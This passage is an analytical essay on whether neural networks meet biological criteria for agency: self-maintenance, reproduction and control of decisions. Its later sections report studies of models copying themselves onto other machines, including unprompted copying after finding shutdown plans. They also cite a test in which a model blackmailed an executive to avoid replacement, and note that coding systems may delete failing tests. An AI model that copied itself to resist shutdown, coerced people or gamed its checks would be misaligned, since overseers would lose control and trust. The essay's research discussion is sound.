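Suppose a bacterium's viability averages 5 units over ten minutes if it swims towards sugar and 2 units if it swims at random. J is then 50 for the first policy and 20 for the second, so the bacterium's behaviour makes a large difference. If a chatbot's servers run equally well whatever it writes, J is the same for every policy and 𝒜 is 0.

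The measure seems to capture how much a system has at stake, which is not quite the same as agency. A well-fed rat in a safe cage would score lower than a starving rat, though it may be just as much an agent. A dying patient whose choices cannot affect how long he lives would score 0, yet he can decide whom to see and what to tell them. The score also depends on what V measures. If V measured whether a company keeps the chatbot in service, the chatbot's answers would affect V, because companies withdraw models that perform badly.

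Solé and colleagues use the definition to explain what they call the agency gap. They place living and artificial systems in a space whose dimensions include computational complexity and agency, and the artificial ones cluster where computational complexity is high and agency is low. People can copy, pause or reset a machine without loss to it, and its failures have few lasting consequences for it.

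The ability to pause is weaker evidence than the rest. Tardigrades, which are tiny animals, can dry out, stop nearly all activity and revive when water returns, and they are still agents when active. Copying also protects a file of weights better than it protects a running instance. If someone deletes the only copy of a long conversation, the weights survive but the instance is gone. However, the instance does nothing to prevent this unless someone has given it a reason and the means.

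### Language models and the three conditions

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the conditions of individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry to language models such as those behind ChatGPT. They conclude that the models fail the first two and partly fail the third.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that large language models are not individuals because people build and maintain them. The two also find it hard to say what the individual would be. It might be the text being processed or the transformer's blocks, and the hardware beneath both works the same way whatever it computes. A bacterium is easy to identify as an individual because it makes its own boundary.

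Language models fail the normativity condition because nothing they do puts them at risk and because training measures their errors by an outside standard. (Whether training can give a network goals of its own is a separate question.) As evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model never detects a mistake unless a user asks about it, although it can often find the mistake when asked. This evidence is weaker now that reasoning models write out intermediate steps and often correct themselves along the way. But a model can correct its arithmetic even if a wrong answer poses no risk to it, so the main objection remains.

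Barandiaran and Almendros reach a mixed verdict on asymmetry, which concerns how much of an interaction originates with the system. A model alone responds only when prompted, and they compare its response to something rolling downhill. They also compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs. Adding memory, planning and tools lets the model rewrite "the landscape" through which it rolls, so more of the interaction originates with the system. Engineers can bring a system closer to meeting this condition by building a better runtime, but more tools would not make the system produce itself.

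Barandiaran and Almendros prefer to call a language model a "library-that-talks". Its text has the structure of purposeful speech because it learned from people who had purposes. They accept that if having a mind means drawing inferences from internal representations of the world, it is hard to deny that language models are agents. Their conclusion that language models are not agents therefore depends on the link between agency and self-production.

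### Whether any machine could qualify

Jaeger goes further and argues that no algorithm can be an agent, even inside a robot. He points out that engineers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. A cell has no such separation, because its genes specify the enzymes that read and copy the genes, and those enzymes work only after they fold in a fluid that the whole cell has to regulate.

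Jaeger admits that computers can imitate some of this. Researchers have produced patterns that copy themselves on a simulated grid, and programs that rewrite their own rules. He replies that a simulation must leave something out, citing a mathematical argument by the biologist Robert Rosen and others. He adds that a simulated cell has no effect on the hardware that runs it. But software can affect its hardware in other ways. For example, a program could control robots that mine metal, make chips and repair the computer on which the program runs. The whole system would then maintain itself, even if every chip kept the usual separation between hardware and software. Nobody has built anything close to this, so Jaeger's argument is stronger for present systems than for all possible ones.

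In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) reject machine agency from an organicist standpoint, which treats an organism as more than a collection of molecules. They hold that only cells can show minimal agency. They argue that a living function cannot be separated from the materials that carry it out, whereas a hammer can be made of steel or wood. They add that every organism comes from earlier organisms, and that an AI system could not produce its own hardware. They conclude that any apparent agency in a machine belongs to the people who made it.

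The point about hardware accurately describes current systems. The point about materials conflicts with Maturana and Varela's definition, which depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* is about consciousness, not agency, but it also lists metabolism and digestion among functions that need particular material properties. Even so, different metabolisms might use different chemicals. The requirement of ancestry is the hardest to defend. If chemists assembled a bacterium molecule by molecule, it would swim, feed and starve like any other, and it would be strange to deny it agency because it had no parent.

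### Agents that others keep alive

A common objection to the self-maintenance requirement is that many agents cannot survive without help. A tapeworm has no gut and absorbs food that its host has digested. An infant starves if nobody feeds it, and some patients need a ventilator to breathe.

Defenders of the requirement can answer that these agents depend on others for certain conditions and do the rest themselves. The tapeworm turns its host's food into its own tissue. The ventilator moves air, but the patient's lungs pass the oxygen to the blood and the patient's cells use it. Every organism needs supplies from outside, so needing more of them does not remove closure. Barandiaran and Almendros also distinguish being looked after from acting. When a nurse washes a patient, the patient benefits, but the action is the nurse's. Asking for the nurse would be the patient's own action.

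This answer works for real patients, whose cells still do a great deal of work. It works less well if we imagine surgeons gradually replacing all of a woman's cells with artificial parts that do the same jobs but cannot repair themselves, so that technicians have to service them every week. She still argues with her sister, changes her mind and plans a holiday. If agency requires a body that maintains itself, she stopped being an agent at some point during the operations, although her conduct did not change. Barandiaran and Almendros could say that her habits still sustain themselves, but they would then be relying on the part of their theory that does not require a living body.

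### The phone and its battery

Beaulieu and Kriegman define embodiment as the continual work of forming, adapting and preserving one's own body, and they reject the idea that a body is mainly for moving. They call today's robots "glamour muscles" because the robots copy the look of living bodies while people do this work for them. On this view, a program that could never move through space might, in the right conditions, be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks. They do not conclude that language models are already embodied in this sense.

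They use a phone to show what is missing. Its owner can program it to give increasingly urgent warnings as the battery runs down. But if the battery goes flat, the phone will work as well as before once it is charged, so running out of power has no real consequence for it. An animal that goes without energy for long enough dies.

Beaulieu and Kriegman answer the objection that evolution built hunger into animals much as the programmer built the warning into the phone. They argue that organisms can also change what they are sensitive to, while a machine usually responds only to what its designers chose. They cite an exception built by the cyberneticist Gordon Pask, who grew metal threads by passing current through a chemical solution. He supplied energy for growth only to threads whose electrical output showed some response to sound. The threads became sensitive to vibration, although nobody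 had designed them to be. Pask still decided that sound should matter, and the threads had a stake in detecting it only because he made their growth depend on it.

### The data centre as a body

Step 4 looks weaker if the system is a whole data centre rather than a neural network. Korecki and Carissimo compare a data centre to an organism. Its walls separate inside from outside. Its cooling keeps the temperature between about 18 and 27°C and the humidity between 40% and 60%. Its worn-out parts are replaced, as cells are in a body. It takes in energy and water, and competes for them with people and other living things.

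They see limits to the comparison. A data centre has no desires of its own and cannot reproduce without people. Its computing also seems to have little to do with its upkeep, whereas an animal's brain works largely to keep the animal alive. But they find an indirect connection, because a data centre stays open only if customers will pay for its computing.

This connection comes close to closure of constraints. The chips direct the computing, the computing earns money, and the money pays for electricity, cooling and new chips. But the loop also depends on technicians, managers, customers and power stations. If anything here maintains itself, it is the company, or perhaps a larger part of the economy. The network is one component, and the company can replace it with a better one and keep operating. A company may well count as an agent, but that would not make the network one, just as an animal's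 agency does not make its visual cortex an agent.

A data centre could come closer to being an agent's body if the software inside it ran the building, ordered parts, directed repairs and changed its plans when supplies ran short. It would still depend on factories elsewhere, but animals also depend on things they did not make. It would matter more whether the software did these things because its own operation was at risk or only because an engineer had assigned them.

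### Where goals came from and what they are now

Another objection, to step 3 itself, is that self-maintenance may explain how goals first appeared on Earth without being necessary for having them. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any animal flew, but a feather on a modern wing helps a bird fly whether or not it keeps the bird warm. Similarly, the ability to pursue goals may have evolved because it kept organisms alive, and may now work in systems that have no life to preserve.

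People have many goals that have no bearing on their survival. A woman who plants an oak for her great-grandchildren will never see it fully grown. If she learns that the soil is too wet, she chooses another place, and if someone offers her a full-grown plastic tree, she refuses. These responses show that she wants a living oak, and they would show it even if her health did not depend on anything she did.

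Defenders of step 3 can reply that the woman is alive, and that her wishes belong to a person who has kept herself going for decades. They would say that without some basis like this, nothing distinguishes a system's own goal from a target someone else has set. The challenge is fair, and flexible behaviour alone may not meet it, since a hired gardener could make the same choices about the oak because the woman pays him. But the gardener is also alive, and his metabolism doesn't make the goal his own, so self-maintenance doesn't settle whose goal it is.

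Step 3 is therefore best read as part of one definition of agency. That definition fits bacteria well and explains how something can matter to a simple creature, but step 3 is less convincing as a requirement for every agent. A network could fail it completely and still pass the causal test, under which a system is an agent if it adapts when the effects of its actions change.

### Living cells and replaceable chips

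The comparison between a network and a brain region leaves out that neurons maintain themselves, while the chips that run a network do not. A neuron in V1 may live as long as the animal, but it breaks down and replaces most of its proteins within days or weeks. It also repairs its membrane and pumps charged atoms across it. A chip does not rebuild its parts after it is made. If it fails, software can move its work to other chips, but a technician has to install a replacement.

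When a V1 neuron fires, it uses up energy and then restores its own supply. Running an artificial neural network heats the chips and slowly wears them, but nothing in the computation repairs that wear.

V1 is still not an agent, because each of its cells maintains itself but the region as a whole depends on the animal. But V1 is made of things that meet the self-maintenance requirement, and a network is not. V1 keeps rebuilding itself for decades if its blood supply is intact, whereas a server with a steady power supply runs only until a part wears out.

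## Whether an agent must be able to reproduce itself

Another premise of the argument against calling networks autonomous agents is that an agent must be able to reproduce. Most definitions of agency leave this out, but a well-known one from biology includes it. The requirement matters more now that researchers report that language models can copy themselves, or other models, from one computer to another. These results bring networks closer to being agents if reproduction is part of agency, and otherwise matter mainly for security.

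### Animals that cannot reproduce

Almost all mules are sterile because the 31 chromosomes they inherit from their donkey father and the 32 from their horse mother rarely pair up well enough to make eggs or sperm. A mule can still refuse to cross a bridge that feels unsafe, remember which gate leads to the feed, and try another gate if someone locks the first.

Worker honeybees are normally sterile, so they are harder than the mule to dismiss as an accident of breeding. They make up nearly all of a colony, and most never lay an egg. A worker that finds a patch of flowers empty flies to another, which is roughly the kind of adaptation that the causal test from Kenton and colleagues is designed to detect.

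A defender of the requirement could reply that the colony is the real agent. Colonies reproduce when an old queen leaves with many of the workers and a new queen takes over the hive. On this view, a worker is part of the colony in the way a brain region is part of an animal. But the worker could also be an agent, since agents can be parts of larger agents, and she has her own senses, wings and memory.

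If each agent must be able to reproduce by itself, the requirement also wrongly excludes fertile animals that reproduce in pairs, such as rabbits. It would be odd to say that a rabbit isn't an agent until it finds a mate.

### Kauffman's definition

In his book *Investigations* (2000), the biologist Stuart Kauffman linked agency to both reproduction and the use of energy. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, combines two of Kauffman's statements to define an autonomous agent as an autocatalytic system that can reproduce and capture energy to carry out at least one thermodynamic work cycle. A system is autocatalytic if it makes substances that speed up its own production.

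A work cycle uses a flow of energy to do something that would not happen by itself and then returns to its starting state. In a steam engine, hot steam expands and pushes a piston. The steam then cools, the piston returns, and the engine is ready for the next stroke.

Kauffman imagined a tiny system that would meet both conditions. A short strand of DNA joins two shorter pieces into a new strand like itself. Breaking down an energy-rich molecule pushes this reaction further than it would otherwise go, and light then restores the molecule so the cycle can repeat. A steam engine would not qualify because it doesn't reproduce itself. A strand of DNA that only copied itself until the materials ran out would not qualify either, because it wouldn't complete a work cycle. A bacterium qualifies easily, since it uses the energy in its food to grow and divide.

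The usual reply is that reproduction is a property of lineages, not of individual agents. Maturana and Varela argued that a system must already exist as a unit before it can reproduce, so reproduction cannot be part of what makes it a unit. Natural selection does need reproduction, but it changes populations over many generations, while an individual bacterium can act within seconds, for example by swimming towards sugar.

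An experiment with bacteria supports the reply. The antibiotic cephalexin stops *E. coli* from dividing but lets it keep growing, so the cells become filaments up to 50 times the normal length. These filaments still swim towards chemicals that attract them, much as ordinary cells do. On a strict reading of Kauffman's definition, the drug would have ended the cell's agency without changing its behaviour much.

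Kauffman's definition may still help explain where agents came from. Without reproduction, there would have been no natural selection to produce cells that swim towards food. But this only requires that a cell's ancestors reproduced, and a cell that cannot reproduce can still inherit the ability to swim towards food.

### Viruses

Viruses suggest that reproduction isn't enough for agency, because they multiply very successfully but arguably aren't agents. Hossaini contrasts them with bacteria, which process energy and change their surroundings, whereas a virus outside a cell is inert. Soto and Sonnenschein also think viruses only appear to have agency. They accept that a virus can replicate with the help of a host cell, and even describe this as a self-preserving goal, but argue that a virus isn't organised in a way that could produce active behaviour by itself.

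Whether a virus is an agent is less clear once it has infected a cell. Some viruses that infect bacteria make the cell release a small molecule, which builds up as more cells are infected. When there is a lot of it, newly arriving viruses tend to lie dormant in their hosts instead of killing them, which saves some hosts for later. Some biologists therefore regard the infected cell as the living form of the virus and the particle outside as something like a seed. Even on this view, the inert particle isn't an agent, because only the infected cell has a metabolism and a membrane.

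Viruses are also an imperfect test of whether reproduction is enough for agency, because they need a host cell to carry out most of the steps in their reproduction.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need in order to build another machine like itself. His scheme has four parts:

- **The constructor** (A) reads a description of a machine and builds that machine from loose parts.
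- **The copier** (B) duplicates a description without acting on it.
- **The controller** (C) switches the other two on in the right order.
- **The description** (I) lists how to build A, B and C.

Reproduction then takes three steps:

1. The controller gives the description to the constructor, which builds a new A, B and C.
2. The controller gives the same description to the copier, which makes a second description.
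3. The controller puts the second description into the new machine and releases it.

The machine (A + B + C) + I has produced another (A + B + C) + I. If it skipped the second step, the new machine would work but could not reproduce, because it would have no instructions to build from.

In von Neumann's design, the description only has to cover A, B and C, because the copier duplicates the description without interpreting it. This avoids an apparent infinite regress, in which a complete description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on. The design also allows for evolution. If an error changes the description, the constructor builds a different machine, and the copier passes the error on to that machine's descendants.

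Cells turned out to work similarly. They read their DNA to make proteins and copy it for the next generation. The table compares what does each job in several cases.

| What reproduces | Description | Who copies it | Who builds the rest | Who controls the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Its DNA | The bacterium | The bacterium | The bacterium |
| Virus | Its genes | The host cell, sometimes with viral enzymes | The host cell | Virus and host together |
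| V1, the primary visual cortex | Genes that the whole animal shares | The parents' bodies | The growing embryo | The parents' bodies and the embryo |
| Language model on a second computer | Files that contain its weights and runtime | The model's runtime and the computer's operating system | People and factories | The model, if its runtime allows it |

A machine could meet all of von Neumann's conditions without being an agent. It could follow the same steps regardless of its surroundings, and keep building copies on a beach while the tide carried them away. Reproduction is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agency.

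### What a language model copies

The copying in the last row of the table depends on an existing computer. A language model's files correspond to the description, and any ordinary computer can copy them. Once someone or something starts the files on a second machine, there are two working systems. But nobody has shown a language model building the second machine, which takes mines, chip factories and power stations. In this respect, a self-copying model is more like a virus than a bacterium, because it brings a description to equipment that others have made.

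Copying can also be more or less complete. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, count a copy only if it runs separately from the original and can do the same things. They mostly chose models whose weights anyone can download. A system built on a company's private model could copy its runtime to another computer, but the copy would still send its questions to the company's servers. If the company switched those servers off, both the original and the copy would stop.

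A weaker definition would include too much. A simple computer worm, a program that spreads from one machine to the next, could carry a language model with it. The number of working models would rise even though none of them had done anything to cause this.

### Tests of self-copying

Pan and colleagues tested 32 systems, each with a different model but the same runtime. They told each system to replicate itself, which meant copying its own weights, and gave it ten attempts. An attempt succeeded if the copy ran on its own and answered a greeting. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, and the two built on Mistral Large and the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 succeeded in 70% of their attempts.

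The researchers had made the task fairly easy. The original and the copy ran in separate software environments on one physical server, the instruction allowed the system to use the second environment, and the system's own files contained scripts for starting the model. The systems still had to work out the order of the steps and install some missing software. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. It gives the success rate of a 14-billion-weight model as 10% in one place and 30% in another, and the number of successful systems first as eleven and later as nine.

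An earlier paper from the same group, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), tested only two models. Copying files within a prepared server falls far short of surviving on machines whose owners are trying to remove the copy, though the title suggests a single line that a system either has or hasn't crossed.

The UK's AI Security Institute has instead tested the separate abilities that a model would need to copy itself. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, sets 201 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, setting up copies on other computers and keeping them running. None of the models could do everything. The institute reports that they were good at tasks such as navigating the websites of computing providers, but struggled to set up copies and keep access to the computers.

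The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 described success rates on component tasks rising from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The tasks took place in simplified settings, and the institute does not claim that a model able to do every component could complete the whole process. If a full replication needed four steps in a row and a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each, its chance of completing all four would be 0.6⁴, or about 13%.

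Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, California, tested the whole sequence in May 2026. One version of the open model Qwen, with 122 billion weights, copied itself in 6–19% of attempts, depending on the kind of target. A newer, smaller version, with 27 billion weights, succeeded in 33%. A successful copy could then repeat the process on another machine. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%, but both were copying Qwen's weights, so they were reproducing another model rather than themselves.

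Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the target machines were deliberately vulnerable. The experts it consulted worried more about criminals using such systems than about systems acting alone. Futurism quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He thought even moderate monitoring would make the result less alarming, because moving 100 gigabytes across a company's network at every step would be easy to notice.

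Size is less of an obstacle for small models. Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) reports experiments they carried out at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In one, a model with 26 billion weights ran across 15 cheap television boxes. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), it produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 400-token reply would take about 17 minutes. The researchers had installed the model themselves, so the experiment tested whether such hardware could run the model, not whether the model could copy itself.

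They tested spreading separately, on a simulated network of eight devices. The open model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report, it reached seven in the fifth, and it was spreading a different model, which had 8 billion weights. This was not self-replication as Pan and colleagues define it, because the model on the new machines could not do everything that GLM-5.2 could.

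The simulated devices did not ask for a password, and La Nouvelle Tribune quotes the researchers as saying that the result is an upper limit on success in the real world. In Nolan (2026), *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, objects that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate what its headline claimed. His objection is fair for small models. Those with 30 billion weights or fewer completed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them, and Zhou and Freeman only predict that such models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, if they keep improving at the same rate.

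### Copying on instruction

Kurtzer also pointed out that the researchers had started the programs and told them to spread. Researchers did the same in the main trials of the other studies. The copying was still real, and a system that can spread when a criminal tells it to is a security concern. But the tests are much better evidence of what the systems can do than of what they would do without being told.

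Pan and colleagues describe one exception. In some trials, a system working on an unrelated task came across plans to shut it down, and some systems then copied themselves without being told to. This is better evidence of initiative, but the researchers had set up a situation in which copying was an obvious response. Language models are also trained on many stories in which a machine escapes before its owners can switch it off, so the systems may have been continuing that pattern. Trials that varied the consequences would help to separate these explanations. If a system stopped copying itself once it was told that the copy would not run, that would suggest it had been copying for the sake of the result.

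Living things can reproduce without aiming to. A cat mates without planning to have kittens, and a bacterium divides without any plan, but in both the process comes from the organism's own organisation. A language model has no comparable process that makes it copy itself after a period of use. It copies itself only when something in its instructions, surroundings or training leads it to, so a model that could copy itself perfectly might never do it.

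### Spreading without intelligence

Hossaini thinks the danger comes from a machine's ability to reproduce, not from great intelligence. He describes a robot from the 1990s whose small neural network learned to avoid obstacles and recognise objects. If such a machine could make its own replacements, he argues, it could do widespread harm, as smallpox and zebra mussels have done. He calls these possible machines "biodigital agents" and thinks people who write safety rules should pay more attention to them.

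A short calculation supports his main point. Let p be the chance that one attempt produces a working copy, and n the number of attempts each copy makes before someone removes it. Each copy leaves np copies on average, so their number grows only if np is greater than 1. Qwen's lowest success rate in the Palisade tests was p = 0.06, at which each copy would need at least 17 attempts. At p = 0.33, four would be enough. Intelligence affects growth only if it changes p or n, and an unintelligent program can have high values of both.

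Defenders can reduce n by finding copies sooner. La Nouvelle Tribune gives the example of Mirai, an older program that infected household devices. When internet providers cut off infected customers, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when customers received no notice.

Intelligence could still help a program to spread. Zhou and Freeman note that a language model might work out how to run on an unfamiliar device, which ordinary malicious programs cannot do. Their small models also improved over several generations of copies. Nolan reports that when each model left notes for the next, the success rate on one part of the task rose from 45% to as much as 84%. The weights did not change, so the improvement came from other material the copies inherited, such as these notes.

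Hossaini follows Kauffman in treating reproduction and the capture of energy as marks of agency, and recommends engineering standards that would stop machines from collecting energy directly from their surroundings. Such a rule might prevent a self-fuelling robot, but it wouldn't cover a model that copied itself onto a television box and used electricity the owner was already paying for. His proposal to monitor the energy use of digital systems would be more likely to detect this. His warning also doesn't depend on calling these systems agents, since smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people and he doesn't consider the virus that causes it to be alive.

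### How a brain region reproduces

Mature neurons in V1 do not divide, and nothing in V1 makes another V1. A child has a V1 because a fertilised egg grows into a whole animal. The child doesn't inherit the connections that its parents' visual cortex formed through experience, so it has to learn to see for itself. A copy of a network's weights, by contrast, keeps everything the network learned in training.

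A network with a suitable runtime can also carry out some of the steps of its own copying, whereas V1 can't carry out any. The third step of the argument against network agency, that networks resemble a brain region, is therefore weaker for reproduction than it first appears. But this ability does little to make a network an agent. If surgeons could grow a slice of V1 into a complete new V1 in another animal, the tissue would be easy to copy, but its only standard of success would still be its role in the animal.

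### Humans and AI as one reproducing unit

Biologists have also asked whether AI could become part of something else that reproduces. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that people and AI systems might come to depend on each other so closely that natural selection would act on them as a unit.

Such a change has happened before. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the energy in animal cells, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They can no longer survive outside the cell, and they pass to the next generation only when the cell or the animal reproduces. Selection therefore favours combinations of cell and mitochondria that work well together.

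Humans and AI already depend on each other to some extent. People build the computers and decide which models to keep, while AI systems influence what people read, buy and believe. But for selection to act on combinations of humans and AI, those combinations would also have to differ, reproduce, and pass on their differences. A child doesn't inherit a parent's chatbot the way it inherits its mother's mitochondria. Millions of unrelated people use the same model, and a company can replace it for all of them overnight. Families or nations that used AI differently might have different numbers of descendants, but their children could easily switch to other systems.

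If such a unit did form, the AI in it would not necessarily become an agent. It might become like a mitochondrion, which has its own DNA and divides inside its host cell but lost most of its independence when it became part of that cell.

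## Who decides when a neural network acts

The last premise of the argument against calling networks autonomous agents is that an agent makes its own decisions. A decision involves setting a goal, producing options, choosing between them, starting and stopping the work, and correcting mistakes after feedback. Different parties can control these parts. Much of a mouse's brain takes part in a single choice, whereas the user, the network, the runtime and the developer share the work in an AI system.

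### One repair, step by step

Suppose an online shop's software adds up the prices on an invoice. A programmer has written a test that gives it three prices of 6.6633 and expects a total of 19.99. The software rounds each price before adding, so it returns 19.98 and the test fails. The programmer asks a coding system to fix this.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the loop such systems typically follow. On each pass, the runtime gives the network a prompt containing the request, a description of the available tools and a record of earlier steps. The network outputs reasoning and a command for the runtime to carry out.

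The programmer sets the goal only in outline. The system could make the test pass by rounding the total instead of each price, by changing the expected answer to 19.98, or by deleting the test. The programmer wants the first but probably didn't think to say so. Whether the system does what the programmer wants depends largely on the developer, who trained the network and may have added standing instructions to the prompt. The runtime can also rule out the last two options by blocking changes to test files.

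The developer chose the tools, such as reading a file, editing a file and running the tests, but the network has to come up with the possible repairs itself because nobody listed them. It can also come up with options that nobody wanted. The mathematician Mumford (2026), in *AIs and Humans with Agency*, recounts a test by Anthropic in which a model worked as an office assistant. Planted emails revealed an executive's affair and the company's plan to replace the model, which then threatened to expose the affair. The researchers had set up a situation that invited blackmail, but they had not listed it as an option.

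The network and the runtime together determine the choice. Suppose the network has written "The fault is in the" and gives the next word a probability of 0.9 for "rounding" and 0.1 for "test". The runtime then uses a random number generator to pick a word according to those probabilities, so about one run in ten starts with the wrong diagnosis. A repair involves hundreds of these draws, and later reasoning can correct an earlier mistake. If the developer sets the runtime to always take the most probable word, the network's output alone determines the choice.

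The programmer starts the work by sending the request. The network can end it by writing a final answer instead of another command. The runtime may stop it sooner, for example after 50 steps, a limit the developer chose without knowing about this invoice.

The network gets feedback when the runtime runs the test and adds the result to the text. The programmer decided what counts as success by writing the test. If the test fails, the network's next output determines what the system does, within any limit the runtime sets on further attempts.

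We can check which party determined an outcome by changing one and keeping the others the same. Suppose two networks face the same failing test in the same runtime. If one corrects the rounding error and the other deletes the test, the difference lies in the networks. If a single network fails when the runtime allows three attempts but succeeds on its fifth when the runtime allows more, the runtime made the difference. Often, changing either the network or the runtime would have altered the result, so neither determined it alone.

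### Control inside and outside the network

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* calls this division of work between a trained network and a separately engineered runtime "Cartesian agency", after Descartes' division between mind and body. The term describes software and implies nothing about minds. The "cut" is the boundary between the network and the runtime.

Control is exogenous when it lies outside the trained network, in software or in people, and endogenous when the network has learned to exercise it. Either kind can serve the same function, such as deciding when to stop. A 50-step limit in the runtime is exogenous, while a learned tendency to stop once the tests pass is endogenous.

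The location matters because the network can respond only to what the runtime writes into its prompt. If the prompt does not mention the 50-step limit, the network cannot ration its steps. Small changes in how the runtime describes a tool or records past steps can also change what the system does on the same task. A capable network may look weak in a poor runtime, and a minor repair to the runtime may improve the results a great deal.

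The written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to who or what decided. It can be a plausible story that the network produces alongside its choice, and researchers have manipulated such reasoning without changing the real basis of the output. The system may therefore have edited that line for a reason other than the one it wrote, "The fault is in the rounding."

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes three design pathways, which differ in where developers place control. The table applies them to the failing test.

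| Design | Where most control lies | What happens to the failing test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded service | With people and fixed rules | The system suggests a repair and the programmer makes it | People may follow bad advice |
| Cartesian agent | Divided between network and runtime | The system edits the code and reruns the test under the runtime's rules | Sensitive to details of the runtime, and errors can build up |
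| Integrated agent | Inside the trained network | The system has learned when to investigate, edit, try again and stop | Harder to inspect and restrain |

These designs lie on a continuum, and formal control can differ from actual control. If a programmer approves every suggestion without reading it, the network is formally a bounded service, but in practice it chooses the repairs.

Coding systems are moving along this range. Developers increasingly train networks on whole sequences of tool use and reward the final result, so the networks learn to choose tools, recover from errors and decide when to stop. The runtime may look the same as before but make fewer decisions. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that control will keep moving into the network unless someone deliberately resists it. It also warns that a system trained hard on results may learn to exploit gaps in the checks.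 A coding system, for example, might learn to delete failing tests.

A system under external control may still make decisions. An employee with a deadline, a list of permitted software and a manager who can cancel the project still decides how to fix a bug. The coding system differs from her because its runtime also handles functions that her own mind performs, such as keeping memories and turning a chosen action into a movement.

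### Layers of control in a brain

Brains also divide control among several systems. Circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem keep posture and breathing steady. Loops through the basal ganglia help select among competing actions, and the cerebellum uses errors to correct movements. Chemical signals adjust learning and motivation in many regions at once. The cortex influences the other systems with predictions. During evolution, newer circuits mostly adjusted older ones and rarely replaced them. Mumford adds that different areas of the prefrontal cortex may assemble plans, manage subgoals, compare plans and detect conflicts, though he calls these roles more conjectural.

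Both the coding system and an animal divide labour among their parts, but *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points to a difference in how those parts connect. Each layer of a brain keeps its own internal state and learns in its own way, and the layers exchange signals continuously. When a cup starts to slip, fast circuits tighten the grip before the person thinks about it. In a Cartesian agent, the network and the runtime can exchange only text or similar symbols. If the coding system breaks a second function while repairing the first, nothing in the network responds to the damage until a test result appears in its text.

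Brains and language models also acquired prediction for different purposes. Brains predict in order to control the body, and they keep correcting their predictions based on the results of action. Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, and developers later adapt them for action. Learning from text gives the models a large head start, because the text records how people solved problems and corrected mistakes. It also means a model may describe a repair fluently and still misjudge whether it will work in a particular program.

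A decision-maker may not need a brain's architecture, since some features of brains may reflect their evolutionary history or limited energy supply. But if nobody has programmed the runtime to detect a problem, and the network receives no sign of it, no part of the system can respond.

### How training could give a system a goal

Even if a network does most of the choosing, its goal may be someone else's. The philosopher Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that one kind of training can give a system goals of its own.

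He starts from Fred Dretske's theory that action depends on learning. A bird that learns to eat red pellets has an internal state that occurs when red pellets are in view. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state, partly because the state goes with red pellets. For Dretske, this makes the pecking an action.

Butlin objects that AlexNet, a network from 2012 that labels pictures, meets the same conditions. It has internal patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" when those patterns occur. Yet it doesn't seem to pursue any goal. The heart likewise has a function that it can fail to perform, but it has no goal.

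In his view, AlexNet lacks a history of learning that took account of instrumental value, which is the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. AlexNet learned by comparing each answer with the correct label, and its answers never affected which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward instead of the correct output, and its next situation depends partly on what it just did. To do well, it has to learn which actions lead to situations where more reward is available.

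A method called Q-learning shows how this can happen. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action there with the highest estimate, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

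Suppose a small program learns to repair tests. Reading the error message earns nothing, but editing the faulty line afterwards earns 10 and ends the task. All value estimates start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the program corrects each estimate by half the error. On the first attempt, reading the message produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its value stays at 0. Editing the line produces an error of 10 − 0 = 10, so its value rises to 5. On the second attempt, reading the message allows an edit with an estimated value of 5, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 and the value of reading rises to 2.25. The program will learn to read the message because doing so allows it to make the rewarded edit, even though reading itself earns nothing.

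Butlin holds that this history explains both why the system produces an output and what would count as success. He attributes the goal to the whole system and only functions to its parts, because it is the whole system that interacts with its surroundings over many steps.

On Butlin's account, a system that learned in this way remains an agent after its training stops, because its outputs still result from that history. Most frozen networks fail the causal test from Kenton and colleagues, however, because they no longer adapt when the effects of their actions change. The results differ because Butlin's account depends on why the system acts as it does, while the causal test depends on what it would do if things were different.

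The weakness of an account based on history is that it can classify two systems differently even when they behave identically. Suppose engineers record what the program does in every situation and train a second network to copy it from correct examples. Butlin says that the second network is not an agent, because its own training ignored the consequences of its outputs. Someone would have to check the training records to tell which of the two had goals. Similarly, he thinks that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent.

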